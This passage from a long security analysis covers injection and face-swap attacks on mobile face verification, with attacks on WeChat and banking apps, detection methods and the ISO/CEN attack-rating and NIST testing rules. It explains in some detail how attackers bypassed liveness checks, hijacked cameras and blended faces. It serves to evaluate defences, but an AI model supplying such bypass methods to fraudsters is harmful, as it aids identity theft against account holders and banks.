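- Data consistency: the face, the settings and the results stay the same from one step to the next, and the server checks this itself.

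The researchers examined more than 80 apps, at least three for each library they could test, and every one was vulnerable to at least one attack. They published detailed scores for 12 well-known apps. None of the 12 could reliably detect that it was running on a modified phone, and about half had no mechanism for data consistency.

Zhang and colleagues describe four attacks. In a liveness bypass, the attacker makes the app skip its own check and sends the victim's photograph to the server. This worked on the app of USAA, an American financial company, because the phone asked users to blink but the server did not check for liveness. In what the paper calls an AB attack, the attacker passes the liveness check with their own face, then swaps in the victim's photograph before the data reach the server. In a downgrade attack, the attacker changes the settings so that the app uses a weaker check.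 This attack helps only in combination with another. In camera hijacking, the attack that Li and colleagues used on apps, the fake video has to pass the checks on both the phone and the server.

Of the 12 apps, one was vulnerable to the liveness bypass, eight to the AB attack and four to the downgrade. All 12 were vulnerable to camera hijacking "in theory", if the attacker could make a good enough video. The researchers recorded a demonstration for each app. For apps with no other listed weakness, the recording presumably shows camera hijacking, but the researchers may not have tested camera hijacking on the rest.

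The counts are also slightly uncertain because the text and the table disagree. The text uses the insurance app Pingan Jinguanjia as its example of an AB attack, but the table lists only camera hijacking for it, so the true count may be nine. According to the text, the team also found no suitable app for the Linkface and Daon libraries, but the table includes a Daon app and omits Onfido, another of the 14 suppliers.

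Each result is a yes or no, with no success rate or number of attempts. The researchers used test accounts and their own phones. For most of the attacks other than camera hijacking, they needed only one photograph of the victim and an account identifier such as a phone number. But they were experts in reverse engineering apps, and the low cost of the materials doesn't account for that skill.

The team could not test apps restricted to certain users, such as employees of particular companies. These apps are also harder for outside attackers to reach, so excluding them may make the market look more vulnerable than it was.

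### Three rounds with WeChat

The suppliers had fixed all the reported flaws by the time the paper came out, but some of the first repairs failed. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, had to be repaired three times.

The researchers' first attack swapped the face after a strong liveness check on the phone. WeChat responded by having the phone also upload a video, so the server could check that it showed the same face as the pictures. But the server did not check the video for liveness, and a video made from one photograph of the victim passed.

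WeChat then added a liveness check on the server. The phone's screen lit the user's face with a random sequence of colours, and the server checked for the reflected colours. This stopped the previous attack, but Zhang and colleagues found that they could make the sequence predictable and prepare a fake to match it. In its final fix, WeChat protected the randomness and began checking for unusual requests. The researchers considered their attacks very hard to carry out after that, though still possible in theory.

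Other suppliers mostly combined stricter checks with filters for suspicious requests and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. Three companies asked the researchers to retest their products.

### Eighteen mobile libraries

A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong independently found similar flaws. *Living a Lie* (2024) examined 18 mobile face recognition libraries and found security problems in more than half. Wang, Luo and Lau gave the number as 11 of 18 in *The Living Dead*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference. Their attacker has the victim's photograph and full control of a phone, and does not need deepfakes.

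According to Wang and colleagues, the flaws come partly from trade-offs between security and convenience. A video contains about a hundred times as many frames as the one to three pictures an app could send instead, which makes it harder to send over a slow connection. Most mobile apps therefore do part of the liveness check on the phone and send the server the result with a few pictures. If nothing ties the result to the pictures, an attacker can keep the genuine result and replace the pictures. Encrypting the result doesn't prevent this if the pictures are sent separately.

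In one case from the talk, the supplier's library returned an encrypted result along with unprotected pictures. Apps were supposed to send the encrypted result back to the supplier for verification, but another company's software, which connected apps to a banking service, used the library insecurely. The researchers blamed both companies, faulting the supplier for leaving the insecure option open and for flaws in its design.

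They also found two common protections ineffective. Some apps collect motion-sensor data to detect a simulated phone, but an attacker can use a real phone. Some servers run a second check for signs that the image is a photo of a print or screen, but the attacker can submit the original image file.

To estimate how many apps this affected, the group scanned 18,096 apps and found 802 that contained a face recognition library they recognised. These 802 apps had more than 100 million downloads in total, and about 40 per cent of them, or roughly 320, were affected. This figure counts apps with a weak library, not completed break-ins. Some apps may add their own protections or not use the library for verification at all. Zhang and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 apps from their own scan and found five that contained a face verification library but used face technology only for things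 like photo effects.

### Fooling the model or exploiting the app

The three studies cover attacks that need a convincing fake and attacks that depend on how the app and server exchange data. The table shows what each attack required besides a photograph of the victim.

| Attack | What had to pass a liveness check | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video sent to a liveness service | The fake video | Access to the service and knowledge of what it asks users to do |
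| Fake video in place of the camera's | The fake video, on the phone and the server | Control of a phone |
| Skipping the phone's check | The photograph, if the server checks at all | Control of a phone, the victim's account identifier and an understanding of the app |
| Exchanging the face after the phone's check | The attacker's own face on the phone, and the photograph if the server checks | The same, and knowledge of how the app protects its data |
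| Weakening the check's settings | A fake good enough for the weaker check | The same, and knowledge of which settings the server accepts |

None of these attackers needed the face model's weights, a surrogate model or similarity scores. In the last three rows, though, only the model was a black box. The attacker studied the app in detail, which is possible because anyone can download it.

The two kinds of attack also need different defences. A better deepfake detector can stop fake videos, but it doesn't help if the attacker shows it a real face and sends the server a different one. The server can prevent that substitution by tying the face to the liveness result, though it will still accept a convincing fake. Better video generators have made the first two attacks easier since 2022 but have changed little about the others.

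Researchers disagree about whether injected deepfakes or attacks on the app itself are the bigger threat. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) rates injected deepfakes as highly likely and interference with the app's processing or results as unlikely. It assumes that companies protect the app and server well, which was not true of many products in the two app studies. Promon's *App Threat Report Q4 2025* (2025) calls application-level attacks the most common type against banks' face checks, but Promon sells app protection, and its category may include injection done by replacing the video inside an app.

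### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests covered other products, so they don't show how much the products tested in 2021 have improved. Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing* describes an attempt to break Incode's mobile and browser checks with injected video, deepfakes, modified phones and forged documents. No attack got past the mobile version. In the browser, deepfakes had mixed results and injection succeeded repeatedly until Incode fixed the problems. Browsers give users more control over the video source, which probably explains some of the difference.

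A result of zero successful attacks means more when testers make more attempts. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Testers also stop when their time runs out, while an attacker can wait for the next version of the app.

According to NHI Mgmt Group's *AI-driven deepfake attacks expose mobile KYC liveness gaps*, the liveness-check supplier iProov found in December 2025 that attackers could get past mobile checks by injecting face swaps made with readily available tools. Incode, whose conclusion was more reassuring, has an interest in showing that its own product works, while iProov has an interest in showing that other products do not.

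*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested whether asking users to make gestures helps a liveness check against live face swaps. It covered 108 genuine and attack sessions and used the researchers' own liveness system instead of a commercial one. The check performed better overall with gestures than without them. Head turns and combined gestures seemed to work best, while facial expressions brought no clear gain. Against one of the face-swapping programs, covering part of the face gave a worse result than no gesture. A supplier that picks gestures by intuition may therefore choose ones that don't help.

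### Detecting a virtual camera

Some newer defences try to detect video that did not come from a real camera. *Virtual camera detection*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the Kazakh company Verigram, describes a way to do this in the browser. The web page requests changes to the camera's picture size and frame rate, then records the settings the camera reports, the video it actually delivers and how long each change takes. Changes can take longer on a physical camera because it has to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one only runs software. In one example, four of six changes took more than fifty times as long on the real camera as on the virtual one.

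The researchers trained models on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 real injections in which a virtual camera supplied the video. Some injections used prepared pictures or videos, and others used live face swaps. The study did not cover attackers who overwrite the video at a later stage or take over a victim's session.

| Virtual cameras missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 14.6 per cent |
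| 1 per cent | 68.3 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 91.7 per cent |

The paper describes the false-alarm rate as low, but these results contradict that. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, then in 100,000 sessions the detector at its most lenient setting would flag 90 of the 100 attacks, along with about 14,600 genuine users. A flag could prompt a further check, but a bank could hardly reject customers on this evidence alone. The researchers report that a larger training set gave noticeably better results.

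The last row of the table is very uncertain because the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 560 attack sessions, and 0.1 per cent of that is about half a session. The mix of devices may also have made the task easier. Linux computers account for 225 of the attacks but only 9 of the genuine sessions, so a model that learns how cameras behave on Linux can catch these attacks without recognising a virtual camera.

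The researchers may also have missed some attacks when labelling the sessions. They relied on the video and other session data, so an attack good enough to escape notice would have been labelled genuine. The measured error rates therefore cover only the attacks that they could recognise.

To get past this defence, an attacker needs a virtual camera that imitates the delays and limits of real hardware, or a method that doesn't use a virtual camera. The researchers say an attacker could falsify the camera's responses, but they think the effort would probably outweigh the benefit. They did not test such an attack.

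*Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025) proposes checking the video for the tiny irregularities that each camera's sensor leaves in its pictures. In a simulation with three cameras, deepfake videos passed a liveness check but failed the sensor check. The researchers wrote the liveness check themselves, and it looked only for blinking and eye movements, so the result is weak evidence about commercial liveness checks.

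### Motion during the selfie

When people take a selfie, they raise the phone, hold it fairly still and lower it, and the phone's sensors record these movements without any extra effort from the user. Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) tested whether the movements could expose an attack in *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*. They recorded 375 selfies by 30 people with a modified commercial app. Everyone was seated, used the same model of phone and took part in a single session.

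Rantahalvari and colleagues used three kinds of recording in place of real injections. For six recordings, the phone lay on a table or in a mount while another device showed a face to its camera. For eleven, somebody held the phone in front of another screen. The remaining 18 were genuine selfies in which the researchers shifted the recorded capture time by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate a fake video out of sync with the phone's movement. Only these 18 resemble injections, because the others are presentation attacks.

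The table shows the two methods that the researchers highlight, using only the phone's accelerometer.

| Measure | ROCKAD | QUANT with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine selfies rejected | 0 per cent | 2.37 per cent |
| Stationary phone accepted | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Handheld phone accepted | 63.6 per cent | 18.2 per cent |
| Shifted recording accepted | 67.8 per cent | 77.8 per cent |
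| Average over the three kinds of attack | 43.8 per cent | 32.0 per cent |

The averages give each kind of attack the same weight, although there were three times as many shifted recordings as stationary ones. Across all recordings, the method with the lower average accepted 16 of 35 attacks, or 46 per cent. The perfect result for stationary phones is also weak evidence because it rests on only six recordings. Even if the true acceptance rate were almost 40 per cent, all six would be rejected about one time in twenty.

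The researchers also tried to recognise individual users by their movements. The best method had an equal error rate of 1.07 per cent, but it was tested on the same phone, in the same session and on people whose movements it had been trained on. When trained on only ten examples from one user, the methods accepted between 59 and 80 per cent of other people.

Motion evidence can expose an attacker who uses a simulated phone or leaves a real one on a table. It cannot by itself detect an attacker who holds the phone and replaces its video, because the phone's motion is genuine, and Rantahalvari and colleagues explicitly exclude this case for that reason. At most, this attacker would have to keep the fake video in step with the phone's movement, and both methods missed more than two thirds of the shifted recordings.

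## How laboratories rate injection attacks

Research papers usually report an attack's success rate. Evaluation laboratories, which companies pay to test their products, instead measure the effort required by the easiest successful attack. They look for attacks they can repeat, then give each one points for the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and access it needed. The total is the attack rating. A high rating is a good result for the product because it means the attack was hard.

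The two measures can give different impressions of the same product. Suppose a laboratory tries fifteen kinds of fake video, a hundred times each. Fourteen kinds never work and one always does. The overall success rate is 6.7 per cent, but an attacker who finds the kind that works will use only that one and get in every time. The rating excludes the fourteen failures and depends on how hard the successful video was to make and inject. But it doesn't show whether an attack works nine times in ten or twice in a thousand.

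### The European test and the ISO draft

In October 2024, CEN, the European standards committee, approved the first formal method for testing defences against injection, CEN/TS 18099:2024, for provisional use. The specification is valid for three years at first, and after two years CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard.

The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. The French standards body AFNOR proposed it in ISO's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024), and ISO took up the project after a vote that closed in December 2024. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft. The latest date in the original project plan is July 2027, but in February 2026 Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium expected the standard to need almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. It may therefore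 not be published in 2027.

The figures below come from the April 2025 draft and may change. The text attached to the 2024 proposal had the same points, levels and pass rule, and the European specification's table of contents lists the same seven rating factors. The European test therefore probably uses the same or similar numbers.

### Seven factors, counted twice

ISO/IEC divide an attack into two phases. Discovery means creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation means repeating it under real conditions, using the scripts and information from discovery. Each factor receives points in both phases, and the table shows the discovery points first.

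| Factor | Points (discovery / exploitation) | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0 / 0, under a day 1 / 3, under three days 2 / 4, under seven days 3 / 6, under 25 days 6 / 8, over 25 days 10 / 10 | 20 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0 / 0, proficient 2 / 2, expert 5 / 4, several kinds of expert 7 / 6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0 / 0, restricted 2 / 2, sensitive 4 / 3, critical 6 / 5 | 11 |
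| Equipment | Standard 0 / 0, specialised 2 / 4, bespoke 4 / 6, several bespoke items 6 / 10 | 16 |
| Access to the product | Easy 0 / 0, moderate 2 / 2, difficult 4 / 4 | 8 |
| Access to the victim's biometric trait | Not needed or easy 0 / 0, moderate 4 / 4, difficult 8 / 8 | 16 |
| Scrutiny during the attack | None 0 / 0, remote oversight 2 / 3 | 5 |

An attack can score up to 89 points. Attacks with fewer than 10 points, the most worrying kind, get no rating. Those with 10 to 19 points are rated "Basic", 20 to 29 "Enhanced Basic", 30 to 39 "Moderate/Substantial", and 40 or more "High". The evaluator can also mark the time, equipment or scrutiny as "not practical". A single such mark removes the attack from the scale, on the grounds that only an intelligence agency or a similarly powerful organisation could carry it out.

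The knowledge factor corresponds most closely to the distinction between black-box and white-box access. Public information is anything anyone can find or the developer gives to every customer. Restricted information goes to subcontractors and special customers under a confidentiality agreement. Sensitive information is available only to particular teams inside the company, and critical information only to the few people who need it, under strong physical protection. The weights of a face model would usually be sensitive or critical.

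Knowledge can account for at most 11 of the 89 points, or about 12 per cent. The maximum is usually 8 points in practice, with 6 for critical information in discovery and 2 for restricted information in exploitation. ISO/IEC consider it unusual for an attacker to need sensitive or critical information during exploitation, because a script from the discovery phase normally contains whatever the attacker has to know.

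A photograph of the victim, a recording of their voice or a copy of their signature adds no points to the rating. A sample that the attacker could capture only with special equipment and the victim's full cooperation, such as some iris images, can add 16 points.

The query budget counts only as part of the access factor. An attack that works only with the limit on tries switched off gets 2 points in the phase concerned. One that requires switching off a critical defence, such as the virtual-camera detector, gets 4. Score feedback has no points of its own, although some face reconstruction attacks are impossible without it. The evaluator must describe in the report what output the injection detector gives.

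The access factor also seems contradictory. ISO/IEC assume that the attacker has no special advantages during exploitation beyond the results of discovery, yet they award points in that phase for defences that are switched off, even though a real attacker would face the product with its defences on.

### A worked example

Suppose somebody proficient, meaning familiar with this type of product but not an expert, needs just under seven days to develop an attack and just under one day to repeat it. The attack needs only public information, ordinary equipment and a photograph from the web, and nobody is watching. The points are 3 for discovery time, 3 for exploitation time and 2 for expertise in each phase:

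3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10.

The attack is just inside the Basic range. The next table changes one or two conditions at a time.

| Change to the example | Points | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Basic |
| Discovery takes under three days | 9 | No rating |
| Discovery needs sensitive information | 14 | Basic |
| Discovery needs critical information | 16 | Basic |
| Both phases need critical information | 21 | Enhanced Basic |
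| Both phases need an expert and specialised equipment | 21 | Enhanced Basic |

This attack stays in the Basic range even if it requires the company's most closely guarded information, unless the attacker needs such information again for every repetition. Requiring inside knowledge raises an attack's rating, so a black-box attack counts more heavily against a product than an equally quick and simple white-box one.

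An outsider usually has to make up for missing documents with time and skill. Suppose an outside expert spends three weeks finding out what an insider could have read. Discovery time then scores 6 points instead of 3, and discovery expertise scores 5 instead of 2. With exploitation unchanged, the total is 16, the same as for the insider who had critical information and finished within a week. The rating treats the two attacks as equally hard, although the insider and the outsider are very different threats.

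Scoring the phases separately also reflects how easily others can use an attack that an expert shares. If an expert spends three weeks on discovery and produces a script that a layperson can run in under an hour, discovery earns 11 points and exploitation earns none. The attack is rated Basic because anyone who obtains the script can use it. This seems right for injection attacks on apps, where the hard part is often understanding the app, which only has to be done once.

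### What a product must do to pass

A company chooses one of three evaluation levels. Two of the level names also appear in the scale for attacks, so "Basic" can refer to either a level of product testing or an attack with 10 to 19 points.

| | Basic (Level 1) | Substantial (Level 2) | High (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of injection instrument tested | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Injection methods tested | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
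| Working days for the whole evaluation | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | 25 | At least 30 |
| Attacks the product must resist | Up to 19 points | Up to 39 points | All except "not practical" ones |

At Level 1, the company or laboratory only declares that the product meets a list of technical requirements, and nobody attacks the product. At the other levels, the evaluator must choose at least ten attack types, each combining an injection method with a kind of instrument. Deepfake videos made with the same software, for example, are one kind of instrument. Some of the methods and instruments must be missing from the product's own security description.

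To pass, the product must resist every attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation. It must also not reject too many genuine users, since otherwise a product could pass by rejecting everyone.

The evaluator finds a vulnerability when an attack succeeds once, and shows that attackers could exploit it by making the attack succeed again. At the Substantial level, a product fails if that attack is rated below 40 points. At 40 or above, the product passes and can be certified even though the laboratory broke into it, and the report lists the attack as a "residual risk".

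To check how often the system rejects genuine users, the laboratory runs at least 300 legitimate sessions. The rejection rate must match the one stated in the security description, and ISO/IEC advise a maximum of 15 per cent, or 45 sessions in 300. That maximum is lenient for a bank, and Verigram's virtual-camera detector would only just meet it at the detector's most lenient setting.

The draft gives the injection detector's error rate and the whole system's error rate different names but the same formula. The formula counts genuine sessions that the system classifies as injection attacks. Read literally, it would leave genuine customers whose faces failed to match out of the whole-system rate, which is surely not the intention.

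### What the laboratory knows

At the Substantial and High levels, the evaluator works from a "security target", a document that describes the product, what it protects, the threats considered and the defences against them. The developer can write it, or the laboratory can write it with the developer's help. Before testing starts, the evaluator must check that it covers all existing threats.

The test is therefore not fully black-box. The laboratory may not have the model's weights, but it knows which defences to expect, which an outside attacker would first have to find out. The laboratory may also receive source code, error logs or a specially configured version of the product. ISO/IEC require the evaluator to count these advantages in the rating, so an attack that relied on secret documents receives knowledge points.

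A test that gives the testers less information is more like a real attack, but it isn't necessarily harder for the product to pass. The security company Citadelo spent 16 days attacking a product by the Slovak company Innovatrics without source code, internal designs or company documents, as Biometric Update reported in *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*. Both companies say all the attempts failed. Citadelo probably spent some of that time learning things that a security target would have contained.

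### Where the method is weak

The draft sets no minimum number of attempts for each attack type. ISO/IEC reason that it doesn't take many injections to establish whether a kind of fake can succeed repeatedly, but this is true only of attacks that usually work. If an attack has a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a laboratory that tries it 20 times has only about a 6 per cent chance of seeing the two successes it needs. With 100 attempts, the chance is about 60 per cent. The same product could therefore pass at one laboratory and fail at another because the second made more attempts.

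A 2 per cent success rate may be enough for a criminal who can open many sessions, so the laboratory is right to count such an attack. Reporting the number of attempts and successes next to the rating would help a bank judge whether its limits on failed attempts would stop the attack. The draft requires error rates for genuine users but defines no success rate for attacks.

The time allowed for an evaluation also limits what a laboratory can find. At the Substantial level, the 25 days include writing the security target, preparing the fakes, testing and reporting. An attack that takes an expert more than 25 days to develop, but that a proficient person can then repeat within a day, scores 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 20 points, so a product must resist it to pass. The laboratory could hardly develop such an attack from scratch during the evaluation. It would have to bring the attack from earlier work,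 and the draft leaves the choice of attacks to the evaluator's experience.

The points also depend on judgement. ISO/IEC adapted the structure of a smartcard rating method to biometrics, but the draft contains no data showing that, for example, expert skill in discovery should be worth 5 points rather than 3 or 8. Evaluators must then decide which category applies. In the worked example, one evaluator might rate the attacker as proficient with standard equipment, and another as an expert with specialised equipment. The difference is 11 points, as much as the whole knowledge factor is worth.

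An item of equipment can also change category. The July 2024 text gave voice-changing software as an example of specialised equipment, but in the April 2025 draft the editor proposed a 3D camera as the example instead. If an evaluator now treats voice-changing software as standard equipment, an attack that needs it in both phases scores 6 points lower, even though the attack and the product are the same.

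ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that an attack's level can vary over time. Suppose several kinds of expert need more than 25 days, sensitive information and bespoke equipment to develop an attack. Discovery scores 10 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 25 points. Exploitation, or repeating the attack, takes an expert almost a week with the same equipment, which adds 6 + 4 + 6 = 16. The total of 41 points rates the attack High, so a product vulnerable to it can still get a Substantial certificate. A year later, somebody sells a cheap tool that lets a proficient person repeat the attack in a day with an ordinary phone. Exploitation now scores only 5 points, and the total drops to 30. The product would no longer qualify for a Substantial certificate, but it still has the one it was given.

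People who run these tests acknowledge the problem. Allgrove argues that a test's assurance fades, so laboratories need to repeat the test regularly. He points to online communities that exchange information about injection, one of which has 45,000 users. In a sponsored article in Biometric Update, David Yambay of the testing company iBeta said he sees an advantage in the points system because evaluators can lower an attack's score as the skill or access it needs becomes more common. They would have to rate the attack again to do so.

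Speaking from memory, Yambay also gave the upper limits of the European test as 39 points for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. The Level 2 figure agrees with the ISO draft, but the draft has no upper limit for Level 3 except that it excludes attacks that are "not practical". A limit of 49 would excuse a product from resisting many of the hardest attacks.

Finally, two laboratories that each use fifteen kinds of instrument may not use the same fifteen. In July 2026, experts were still discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Until such a list exists, laboratories can issue certificates at the same level after quite different tests.

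### Certificates announced in 2026

Several companies announced results against the European specification in 2026. The table gives the companies' or laboratories' own claims.

| Company | Product | Laboratory | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| iProov | Dynamic Liveness | Ingenium | High, with 1.3 per cent of genuine users rejected |
| Innovatrics | iPhone software kit | CLR Labs | High, with no attacks accepted and 1.3 per cent of genuine users rejected |
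| Persona | Android software kit | CLR Labs | High |
| Identomat | iPhone software kit, version 13.0 | CLR Labs | High |
| Veridas | Injection detector | CLR Labs | High |
| ShareID | Not specified | CLR Labs | High |
| HyperVerge | Injection detector | BixeLab | Level 2 |

The claims are hard to compare because the announcements contain few details, and the ISO draft lets the developer keep the full report private. If the report is private, readers cannot see which attacks the laboratory tried, how many times it tried them or what residual risks it found. Companies also have little reason to announce failures, so readers cannot judge how hard the test is from the number of announced passes.

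Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4* reports that Ingenium could not establish any injection method in 40 days of testing iProov's product. Level 4 is Ingenium's own extension of the European test, with more time and harder attacks. If the claim is correct, it is good evidence that the product is hard to inject into, but it may be of little use for judging how well the liveness check recognises a deepfake. Under the ISO draft, an evaluator who cannot get anything into the data flow doesn't need to make any fakes, so the liveness check could go untested until an attacker found a way in.

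According to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*, Innovatrics reported an attack error rate of zero, but the announcement does not give the number of attempts. Innovatrics and iProov both reported a rejection rate of 1.3 per cent for genuine users. If the laboratories ran the minimum of 300 sessions, that is four rejections, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.4 per cent, even if all the sessions were independent.

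Evaluators tested Persona with at least 15 kinds of injection instrument and at least three injection methods, according to Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard*. Those are the minimums for the High level in the ISO draft. The certificate covers only Persona's Android kit, so it is not evidence about checks in a browser. Identomat's certificate lists a single version of its iPhone software, according to Biometric Update's *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099*, and later versions could fix or introduce weaknesses.

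BixeLab words its results slightly differently. HyperVerge completed testing "aligned with" the European specification, and BixeLab also tested products by Idemia and Advance.AI, Biometric Update reported in *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*. BixeLab's chief executive, Ted Dunstone, said in June that laboratories generally test in alignment with the European method while the ISO standard is unfinished. Buyers have no trusted ranking of products to consult, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*.

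Some of the people who write the standard also test against it. Carta, the director of CLR Labs, is the editor of the European specification, and AFNOR proposed him as leader of the ISO project. Such overlap is common in small technical fields, where few people know how to do the tests. But it means that one laboratory, which earns money from the demand for certificates, has had a large influence on what the test measures.

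European rules are increasing that demand. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, requires testing at the High level for its "Extended" level of identity proofing. This requirement matters to regulated digital identity services and to banks, which must comply with new EU anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas believes few suppliers will finish the testing in time, but it already has a certificate and so benefits from saying this.

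When the face recognition company Paravision proposed a discussion group on injection attacks, it wrote that "there is no shared way of talking about" them (Biometric Update, *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks*). Paravision also warned that organisations relying on these products may struggle to understand what the European specification covers. The specification does not cover presentation attacks, for instance, or test how well a developer has implemented cryptography.

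### What NIST requires

The American approach is to list requirements instead of rating attacks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4, apply to online services of US federal agencies. The volume on identity proofing covers the moment when a new customer first proves who they are. For remote checks, the provider must:

- use technical controls that make it more likely that the pictures come from a real sensor, for example by looking for virtual cameras, simulated phones or phones with their built-in protections removed;
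- analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and test the automated analysis on both forged and genuine material;
- send data only over channels that are encrypted and authenticated.

The provider must record which forgeries it used for testing and how many the system missed, and show this to organisations that rely on the service if they ask. NIST sets no maximum for that miss rate, but the false match rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better, and the system must accept fewer than 7 per cent of presentation attacks. NIST recommends authenticating the camera but does not require it.

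iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* describes the European specification as "referenced in NIST SP 800-63-4". NIST's requirements on injection attacks do not mention it, however, and a European certificate is not a condition for meeting them. iProov (2025) has also made the more modest argument that NIST sets the demands and the European test provides independent evidence that a product meets them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, has meanwhile turned NIST's requirements into criteria that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

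NIST set a query budget for returning users in its volume on authentication. A system may allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it has a sufficiently good defence against presentation attacks. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with the defence, it must switch off biometric login for that account. Agencies may choose lower limits.

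An attacker could use all hundred attempts with about 45 minutes of waiting. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, submitting a hundred different strangers' faces would give about a 1 per cent chance of getting into each account, if every face also passed the liveness check. The limit would also allow the hundred submissions in Kim and colleagues' reconstruction attack, but the attack would work only if the system returned scores, and the attacker would have no attempt left to submit the finished face. At more lenient thresholds, 60 scores were enough, which would leave 40 attempts.

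NIST recommends comparing biometric data on the user's device where possible, because a central server is exposed to attacks on a larger scale. If the comparison takes place centrally, the system must authenticate the sensor or device before capturing the sample. This rule is stricter than the one for new customers, but it is easier to meet because a returning user can have registered a phone beforehand, while the provider has never seen a new customer's device.

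## Recorded attacks on identity checks

Public accounts of criminal attacks come from police, courts and journalists, who often use the word "deepfake" without specifying how the fake reached the verifier. The criminal may have injected a video, held a screen in front of the camera, or taken an ordinary selfie and forged the identity card instead. Researchers who test a product, by contrast, can record exactly what they sent to it. Of the cases below, only the oldest includes a first-hand description of an injection.

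### A hijacked camera in Shanghai

From 2018, two people in Shanghai used a shell company to issue false tax invoices, which required passing a face check on a government platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they used an app to turn photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A specially prepared phone then sent the video to the platform without starting the phone's camera, which is a Type 2 attack in the ISO sense. One suspect said the system "accepted that I was in front of the camera."

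The pair had bought the photographs and matching personal data on the black market. They knew which movements the platform required and how to replace a phone's video. There is no sign that they knew or tested the face model, and they had little need to because they had high-definition photographs of the right people.

The invoices totaled 500 million yuan (US$76 million). The actual loss was the tax their buyers avoided, which was presumably much smaller. A court jailed both people and fined them up to 70,000 yuan, according to SHINE's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. How the authorities discovered the scheme is unclear.

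### Bought data and a bought program

In two later Chinese cases, criminals also used videos of moving faces made from photographs, but the published accounts do not show whether they injected the videos or played them to a phone's camera.

In one case, a man in Nanjing made videos of his victims turning their heads and moving their mouths. He had illegally obtained more than 1.95 million pieces of personal information online, according to the Chinese television report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Can "AI face-changing" bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025). He got into the payment accounts of 23 people, changed the passwords and linked phone numbers for five of them, and used one person's bank card to buy two phones for 15,996 yuan. In October 2024, a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

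A prosecutor said the man had tried many platforms and succeeded on only one. He was therefore probing for a weak product, not for the threshold of a particular model. The weakness was partly procedural, because anyone who passed this platform's face check could change the password without a second proof of identity. The platform has since fixed the problem.

The second case, in Changsha, became public in August 2026. A university student had bought a program that made photos and videos that could pass one bank payment platform's face check, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*. He obtained victims' photographs, identity numbers and payment authentication codes through illegal group chats. Accomplices posing as customer service staff had tricked the victims into installing remote-control apps. The student used the codes and the fake faces to reset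 payment passwords.

The group stole more than 50,000 yuan in four months, and the student was also taking orders from other fraudsters, according to Internet Info Agency's *College Student Sentenced for Illegally Buying AI Tech to Steal $7,000* (2026). The court sentenced him to 22 months in prison. Nothing suggests that he understood how the face check worked. The program's maker had probably tested it on that platform, but the trial coverage does not mention that person.

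### Blended faces at a Dutch bank

In June 2026, an Amsterdam court convicted a 34-year-old man of opening accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* reports that he opened 47 accounts, using three methods. In some applications, the selfie blended his face with the face on the identity document. In others, he pasted a different photo of the holder onto the document, or replaced the document photo with a blend of the two faces.

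A blend can pass because the match threshold leaves room for it. Suppose the templates of two people, x and y, are at right angles, so that their similarity is 0. The template exactly halfway between them is (x + y)/√2, and its similarity to each person is

1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

This is well above the strict thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues estimated for open models. A real blended picture will usually miss the exact midpoint, but it can miss by a lot and still exceed these thresholds. The person making it needs no knowledge of the model.

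The man got some of the identity documents by advertising a flat he had no right to let and asking applicants for a copy of their passport or identity card. Others came from social media, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Police found 39 identity documents and photographs of bank cards on his phone, along with a method for getting past Jumio, an identity verification platform. He had also asked ChatGPT how to get around banks' identity checks. The Jumio method is the clearest sign in any of these cases that an attacker had information about a particular supplier, although Security.NL does not say whether ABN AMRO used Jumio.

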